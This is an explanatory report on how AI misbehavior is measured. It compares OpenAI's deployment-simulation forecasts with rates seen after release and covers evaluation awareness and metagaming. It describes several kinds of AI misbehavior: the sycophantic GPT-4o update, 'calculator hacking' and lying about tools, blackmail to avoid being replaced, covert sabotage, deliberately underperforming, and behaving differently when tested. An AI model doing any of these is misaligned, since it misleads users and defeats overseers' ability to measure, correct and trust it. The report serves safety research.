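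Selection probably explains part of the difference. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new and used cases that the company's existing models were handling badly. OpenAI ran them on the August model only afterwards. As in the invented example, that would make the earlier model look especially bad. Two older self-harm tests in the same document show smaller improvements. Failures fell by 47% when users expressed an intent to hurt themselves and by 44% when they asked for instructions, both less than the 65% fall that OpenAI estimated for self-harm in traffic.

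Training may matter too. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it met obstacles such as broken tools and missing images, and the deception tests use the same kinds of obstacles. That would help explain why the model improved more on those tests than in ordinary conversations, where deception can have many other causes. The sycophancy test used messages that resembled real traffic but could draw out a bad reply, and its result was close to the change OpenAI measured among users.

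The traffic estimates also have weaknesses. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of these rare conversations, and these can hide part of an improvement. For example, suppose a grader marked 100 replies as bad before the update and 35 afterwards, with 20 false alarms each time. Marked replies would fall by 65%, but replies that were actually bad would fall by 81%, from 80 to 15. The self-harm estimate also covers a period when OpenAI was adding other safeguards, so the new model may not have caused all of the improvement.

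As a third measure, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o for severe mental-health symptoms, 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than those on the automated tests, but the clinicians' comparison was with a different model, so they don't show that the automated tests were wrong. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the replies, so a score of 97% on an automated test mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's own definition of a good answer.

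### Whether red-teaming gives an upper bound

The rate in traffic is an average of m(c) over many contexts, and an average can't be higher than its largest value. If red-teamers found the context in which a model was most likely to misbehave in a particular way, the chance of failure there would be an upper bound on the rate in traffic. This partly supports the common view that a red-teaming result is a worst case. People who hold that view often assume that if a model misbehaves 20% of the time when experts are trying to make it fail, it must misbehave less often when nobody is trying.

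Testers never search every context, though, and they usually look for kinds of misbehavior they already know about. The extremism test shows what can happen when the prompts miss a model's weak points. The problem is more serious when nobody tests for the behavior at all, as happened with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

OpenAI began releasing that update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

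OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the results of tests run before the update's release generally looked good, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off".

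The company suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal that rewarded replies users had given a thumbs up and penalized those they had given a thumbs down. This can encourage sycophancy because users sometimes favor more agreeable replies.

This episode is weaker evidence against red-teaming than it may seem. OpenAI wrote that it used red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features, but its account doesn't mention any red-teaming of this update. Testers who had tried to make the model endorse a foolish plan might well have succeeded. The failure shows that a model can do well on one set of tests and still misbehave in ways those tests don't measure.

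It also shows that data from ordinary use can mislead developers who measure the wrong thing. Before the full release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. The company was tracking ratings, preferences and patterns of use, none of which would show that a model was pleasing people by agreeing with them too much. OpenAI recognized the problem only after the full release, when it was also watching users' comments. It has never published a sycophancy rate for the withdrawn version, so nobody can say how much more sycophantic that version was than the tests had led OpenAI to expect.

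OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat sycophancy as a possible reason to block a launch. Those tests help with sycophancy, but they may not cover the next unexpected behavior. Seven months later, GPT-5.1 began "calculator hacking", which meant using its browser to do arithmetic while appearing to search the web. A user could think the model had checked its answer online.

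OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted. In OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5 series, calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior. No pre-release test covered it. Red-teamers are also unlikely to look for it, because they tend to ask for things a model should refuse, and a request that involves some arithmetic is harmless.

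Collecting past failures wouldn't have helped either. The behavior was new with GPT-5.1, so there were no earlier examples to build a set of difficult prompts from. OpenAI's records already contained conversations that could trigger it, but they looked harmless because GPT-5 hadn't shown the behavior in them.

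## Whether test results predict behavior after release

Deployment simulation tests an unreleased model on ordinary conversations from its predecessor's traffic. Williams and colleagues compared the misbehavior rates this method predicted with the rates they measured after release.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
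2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the graders' instructions, and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders count failures in the new model's real traffic.

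In the notation used earlier, the forecast and the real rate are:

forecast = Σ P_old(c) × m_new(c)

real rate = Σ P_new(c) × m_new(c)

P_old and P_new are the mixes of contexts in the old and new models' traffic, and m_new(c) is the new model's chance of misbehaving in context c. The forecast will be accurate if users have similar conversations with the new model and the replay reproduces how it behaves in the real product.

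The method simulates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, so the simulation can't show how the new model would have influenced the conversation from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each from the previous model's traffic. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, meaning the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The other two sets are weaker evidence because researchers who already know the outcomes can adjust their method to fit them, even unintentionally.

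### Predicting whether a problem will grow

Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the four cases involving GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted all four correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted two.

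Part of this advantage comes from the extremism category. The GPT-5 models all passed every extremism prompt, so their scores couldn't show a change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The difference is small, but a test that can no longer detect changes is a problem for a developer who relies on it.

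In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, about what you would expect from chance. These errors matter less because many of the changes were tiny. For example, unsafe help with self-harm went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2, although both methods had predicted a fall.

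### Predicting the rate itself

Predicting the actual rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

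The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. Even a crude forecast will therefore rank the failures in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for a forecast that assumes every rate is the same as it was for GPT-5.2.

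The table compares the two forecasts for some of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | No change |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
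| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |

The simulation came closer to the real rate than the assumption of no change did in 11 of the 20 categories, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

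The overall result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count:

loss = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast and q is the measured rate. This rule penalizes errors about common failures most heavily. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and without that category it would have had the better average score. That lead would have come mostly from lying about tools, where the simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise.

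The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in real use as the simulation had predicted. The method's most striking success also involved this behavior, which the audit would have revealed in GPT-5.1. Simulated conversations can evidently reveal a problem without giving a good estimate of how common it will be.

Four other GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five of these forecasts were too low. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

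### Corrections to the comparison with Challenging Prompts

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts. They registered their first forecasts in early March 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found that they had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting the mistake improved them.

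| Version of the analysis | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final analysis, corrected after the outcomes were known | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The p-values come from a test that reverses the signs of the categories' score differences in every possible combination. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and in the final analysis 24 of them favored the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did. That gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the correction came after the researchers had seen the outcomes, they write that the result should not count as confirmatory.

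The simulation came closer than Challenging Prompts to the behavior seen after release in six of the nine categories. Two of the six were extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had passed every test prompt. In the other seven categories, the simulation was closer in four and Challenging Prompts in three. So the evidence that simulation predicts behavior better is strongest in categories where the test prompts have become too easy.

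### Imperfect replay and changing traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own traffic after release. This gives a third rate, which splits the total error into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of new traffic) × (replay of new traffic / real rate)

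The first part compares GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations in the same simulated setting, so it measures the effect of changing traffic. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how accurate the replay is. The two errors can partly cancel. If the replay halved a rate and the old conversations raised it by 50%, the forecast would be only 25% too low, although the replay alone would have made it 50% too low.

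The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed it. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different results a month later and a developer can't let an unreleased model edit a user's real files.

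This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users will ask next month. Still, the finding comes from a period in which ChatGPT changed gradually. A new feature could bring in new kinds of conversations, and even a perfect replay of old ones wouldn't show how the model handles them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They also found that using only the most recent conversations would probably have reduced the error from changing traffic.

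### Forecasts in OpenAI's safety documents

In March 2026, OpenAI published a forecast with GPT-5.4 that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000. It expected the real rate to be lower, because other safeguards also block harmful replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000, about 36% more than the forecast. That rate implies roughly 440 violations in their sample, so sampling error can't explain much of the gap.

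The revised April forecast was meant to make the replay more realistic, but at 36.5 it was even further from the real rate than the original. GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 would have been a better guess than either forecast.

OpenAI used these estimates mainly to look for large increases, and harassment rose by only 13% from GPT-5.2. Other categories are harder to reconcile with the March document's conclusion that "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behavior were unlikely. After release, calculator hacking and lying about tools both more than tripled. Extremist content rose more than fivefold, although from a very low base. All these rates remained well below 1%, so whether the increases count as very significant depends on whether they are measured in absolute or relative terms.

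OpenAI said in July 2026 that its April forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, couldn't be compared with the later real rates because it had changed its simulation so much.

OpenAI also changed its forecasting method for GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5 so that any fault affecting both equally would cancel out. This method would have improved the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But it would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

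In the July document, OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and that poor replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold (p = 0.1) and didn't adjust for testing many categories. Even if nothing had changed, about one comparison in ten could pass by chance.

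Before a release, OpenAI can measure the quality of its replay by simulating the old model on that model's own traffic. In July, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures don't include error from changes in traffic, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts for Sol would be.

OpenAI roughly checked one forecast in that document. A simulation of coding work inside the company suggested that serious misbehavior would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

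A month later, one of OpenAI's hard tests and its data from real users gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for an August update, describes a test in which a simulated user holds a long, difficult conversation with the model. On self-harm, 9.9% of the updated Sol's replies broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the update on real users.

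The test may have exaggerated the problem, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. OpenAI doesn't give the trial's size. If failures were as rare as with GPT-5.4, 100,000 turns would contain only about four, or about eleven if the rate tripled. The company said it would investigate the discrepancy.

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, includes a simulation of internal coding tasks but no forecast for disallowed content in ChatGPT. Its sections on disallowed content and alignment don't report how the ChatGPT forecasts for Sol turned out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still lists the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. But the detailed comparison of forecasts with outcomes still covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

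### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests this approach with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats without identifying details.

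Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the failure rates in these replies with those in each model's real traffic.

There were good reasons to expect poor results. The conversations were two or three years old, and people who know strangers will read their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

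The average error was still a factor of roughly 2.4 to 3, depending on the analysis. Williams and colleagues put it at 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Some estimates were much further off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about eleven of the real rate, in either direction. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is 50% worse than the last.

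Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the WildChat tests, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the original conversations were with models that predated this behavior. An outsider with access to GPT-5.1's tool calls could therefore have discovered it without OpenAI's private data.

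The estimates were much worse for behavior typical of agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, and found that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few rates close to zero may have inflated that number, because the estimates for all kinds of misaligned behavior were off by a factor of only 3.6 on average. The six categories matter even for ordinary chat because they include GPT-5.4's four most common failures in ChatGPT, which means that estimates from public conversations are least reliable for the misbehavior that users encounter most.

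Hidden reasoning also makes prediction harder for outsiders. When graders couldn't see the reasoning, errors for concealed uncertainty grew about threefold, probably because it is hard to tell from the output alone that a model is hiding doubts.

### Why WildChat and Petri ranked models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, collecting their replies to 10,000 prompts. Companies have different content rules, so the researchers didn't use OpenAI's categories. Instead, they had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag misaligned replies and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

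For the 11 models in both sets of results, this ranking agreed almost perfectly with the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for the automated audits that Leike describes. The rankings agreed even though Petri generates long conversations designed to draw out deception, resistance to oversight and other dangerous behavior, while the other results came from short, mostly mundane chats.

The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. If there were no ties, these figures mean that one model was two places higher in one ranking than in the other, and the rest were in the same order.

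Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results, but don't know which is right. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency toward safe behavior that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, ordinary conversations would be an easy way to learn about dangerous behavior that they almost never contain. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, complying too readily or handling uncertainty badly. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

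The second explanation seems more likely, because the grader counted any fault it noticed in the WildChat replies, and a brief exchange about homework gives a model almost no chance to resist oversight. Even if the first is partly right, an overall ranking can hide a specific danger. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro engaged in covert sabotage in one particular situation, and a good average score on either method wouldn't rule out similar behavior.

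The models' ages could also account for much of the agreement. Newer models tended to do better on both measures, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank a mix of old and new models similarly. A stricter comparison would use only models released at about the same time.

There are smaller doubts about the data. Some points on Anthropic's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. The grader was an OpenAI model and might have favored other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could have the same bias.

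Anthropic could test the two explanations by separating Petri's scores for serious misbehavior, such as undermining oversight, from its scores for everyday faults. If WildChat results still predicted the scores for serious misbehavior among models of similar age, that would be good evidence for a general tendency toward safe behavior.

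## Whether models behave differently when they recognize a test

A test result can mislead if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Replayed conversations should avoid much of this problem because real users wrote most of the text. To check, Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure how readily GPT-5.2 recognizes a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

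### Three measures of recognition

The first measure used a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which read the full record of a conversation or task and judged whether it came from real traffic or a test. The second used a monitor to search the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. The third counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might oversee, grade or reward the model's behavior. Reasoning about whether a hidden check will catch the model counts as metagaming, even if the model never decides whether it is in a test.

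| Source of the samples | Detector calls it a test | Model mentions an alignment test | Model metagames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Tests of math, coding and other skills | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save code in a file named solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

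Two of the figures for scheming tests depend heavily on one of the 15 tests, "Sabotage safety eval", which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of that test's samples and never did so in eight of the other tests. Across the other 14 tests combined, the rate was about 1.8% for mentions of an alignment test and 11% for metagaming. Both rates are still roughly 100 times those in real traffic.

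A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions also undercounts recognition. The grader that Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts flagged GPT-5.2 for reasoning that it was in an evaluation in 10.3 of every 100,000 turns of real traffic, and GPT-5.4 in only 2.2. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may just write down its suspicions less often.

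A newer model can identify more tests than its predecessor yet mention less often that it might be in one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two versions of Claude after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unasked fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

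### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Awareness makes a test inaccurate only if the model recognizes tests more often than it mistakes real use for a test, and only if that belief changes its behavior. For a given scenario, let w be the share of cases in which the model believes it is in a test. Let m_aware and m_unaware be its chances of misbehaving with and without that belief. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then:

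test rate − real rate = (w_test − w_real) × (m_aware − m_unaware)

Suppose a model recognizes 60% of tests and mistakes 5% of matching real situations for tests. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and 2% of the time when it suspects a test, the measured rate will be 5.2%, while the real rate will be 9.6%. If suspicion instead raises misbehavior to 20%, the measured rate will be 16% and the real rate 10.5%. If suspicion makes no difference, the test will be accurate even if the model recognizes it every time.

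Williams and colleagues had monitors read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate two influences on its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the influence of believing it was in an alignment test averaged 1.14 in scheming tests and 0.0006 in real traffic. On a scale from 0 to 100, the influence of metagaming averaged 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real traffic. All these averages include samples in which the monitors found no such reasoning.

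Recognition can also be nearly universal but have almost no influence. The detector identified 99.93% of the samples from AIME, a mathematics competition, as tests, but the average influence of metagaming there was 0.25 out of 100, since knowing that a math problem comes from an exam doesn't make it easier to solve.

The influence ratings don't show whether awareness made GPT-5.2 behave better or worse. Research on o3 suggests that either can happen. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks o3 through a stage of training meant to improve its capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, even though it received no alignment training. In many of the test scenarios, misbehavior stayed common or increased.

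The later stages of o3's training had opposite effects in two scenarios. In one that tempts the model to falsify measurements, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the other, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehavior (here, deliberately doing badly) from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether o3 had improved in the first scenario because it had better motives or whether it had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

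### Apollo's withdrawn claim about GPT-5

Awareness of being tested can correlate with good behavior without affecting it. Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5 before release. Its 24 test environments gave the model chances to act covertly, for instance by sending false measurements to an auditor or breaking a promise not to use a forbidden tool. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports average covert-action rates of 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5. The rate was 28.36% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, meaning one trained without the usual safety restrictions.

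GPT-5 reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 14.4% of samples. Apollo first reported that covert actions were less common in those samples and took this as a sign that GPT-5 behaved well because it had noticed the test. Apollo withdrew the claim after improving its graders and repeating the analysis.

The correlation was still there when Apollo pooled all the samples. Only 7.2% of samples with a covert action showed awareness of an alignment test, half the overall rate. But the environments differed greatly in how often they prompted awareness and how often they prompted covert actions. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

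| Scenario | Misbehavior when the model suspects a test | Misbehavior when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 500 runs (2%) | 10 of 500 runs (2%) |
| B | 20 of 50 runs (40%) | 380 of 950 runs (40%) |
| Both | 30 of 550 runs (5.5%) | 390 of 1,450 runs (27%) |

In each scenario, the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test. When the scenarios are combined, it misbehaves four fifths less often when it suspects a test, but only because it suspects one more often in scenario A, where it rarely misbehaves.

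One of Apollo's real environments, an impossible coding task, contributed to the correlation because GPT-5 rarely mentioned an alignment test there and, by Apollo's first definition, acted covertly in 57% of samples. A stricter definition lowered the rate to 2.1%, which weakened the overall correlation.

In most individual environments, Apollo Research found no significant relationship between awareness of being tested and covert action. In the one exception, covert actions were more common when GPT-5 mentioned an alignment test. The model reasoned at greater length about the ethical conflict when it went on to break the rule, which gave it more opportunity to mention a test, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that suspicion led it to misbehave.

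The wording of GPT-5's instructions had a clearer effect. In the environment about false measurements, telling GPT-5 that nothing mattered except its goal raised deception from 3.4% to 21%. Apollo still couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in real use, because in 48% of samples the model reasoned about how its behavior would be graded, and it sometimes also recognized that the test was about alignment.

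### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments produced some of the highest misbehavior rates in any published test. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. The researchers left the model little choice but to accept being replaced or threaten to expose the affair.

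Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, a report for Fortune, gives the rates for five of the 16 models that Anthropic tested:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. The researchers called that setup "extremely contrived" and said they had forced models to choose between failure and harm. In real work, a model could usually object, ask someone for help or find another way to reach its goal. The models had few such options in the blackmail tests, and the blackmail rates would probably have been lower if they had had more.

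Anthropic later studied why its models had behaved this way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It would have learned those expectations from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction.

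Two experiments support this explanation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high when the AI was called Claude. In the other, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, so they seem to have changed the model's predictions of how an AI behaves more generally.

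The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on scenarios that resembled the tests. Examples that only showed the AI resisting temptation reduced the average misbehavior rate in three tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked about as well on the original tests and better on the audits.

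Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails in the original test, but in situations unlike those it trained on, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 does. A near-zero score on a familiar scenario may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, even if the model never recognizes the scenario as a test.

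Lynch and colleagues included newer models in their 2026 sabotage experiments and counted how often the models voiced suspicion that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the training run far more often than any other model and was also the most suspicious, saying in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With one fewer case in the first group and one more in the second, covert sabotage would have been more common in the unsuspicious runs, so these results can't show whether suspicion mattered.

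### Better behavior or playing along

Tests may understate misbehavior if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. An experiment with a blackmail scenario offers some support for this concern. According to the research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, researchers removed 28 patterns in a model's internal activity that they had linked to recognizing tests. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, while blackmail rose from none of the runs to 13 of 180, or about 7%.

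Other studies disagree about how large the effect is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that saying it was being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. But when Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such statements into the reasoning of several open models, they found little effect on the models' behavior. The review also reports that models trained on documents about how tests work can score better on safety tests without ever mentioning that they are being tested.

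The opposite bias arises if a model misbehaves because the test looks like a story in which the AI is supposed to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues' account of the blackmail results fits this pattern. A model may also recognize an alignment test but guess wrong about what the testers want. In OpenAI's example, a scenario tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The model could recognize the test, decide that the grader rewards obedience, and obey.

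If a model misbehaves in a test because it is playing along with the story, the test overestimates misbehavior in real situations that don't resemble that story. But a real inbox could also contain emails about a planned shutdown and an office affair, and the model might act the same way there.

Both biases could affect the same test, with the model behaving better in some runs because it suspects a test and worse in others because it follows the scenario's plot. The overall rate would then hide both effects. Some published scores also count recognizing a test and changing behavior as a single result. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17% on a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, and describes the score as the share of cases in which a model recognized the test and adjusted its response. Such a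 score can't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test.

### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could learn which bias is at work by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the test | If suspicion improves behavior | If the model is playing along |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model less likely to suspect a test | Misbehavior rises | Misbehavior stays the same or falls |
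| Tell the model that it is in a test | Misbehavior falls, unless the model already suspected | Misbehavior stays the same or rises |
| Keep the same choice but make the story less dramatic | Misbehavior changes little, or rises if the test is now less obvious | Misbehavior falls |

Telling the model that it is being tested is the easiest of these methods to try. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examined whether models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, then compared the answers with those to the original prompts. If the models had already suspected a test without saying so, the added sentence should have made no difference. It changed the answers, so the paper concluded that unspoken suspicion was unlikely to explain the original bias. The same method would suit the blackmail scenario, though a model might distrust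 the added sentence or read it as a hint about how to behave.

Making a model less suspicious is harder, because researchers may accidentally change something else. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues looked for the neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being in a test. They held 5,000 of these neurons at their normal level of activity, which reduced mentions of a test from between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the test, to 1.4% or less.

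One of the models, QwQ-32B, also began to refuse fewer harmful requests. That is weak evidence that it had been refusing because it suspected a test, since refusals fell even in runs where it hadn't mentioned one, and the disappearance of test mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Some of the neurons also push the model toward refusal directly. When Feng and colleagues preserved that part of the neurons' effect, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of a test stayed rare.

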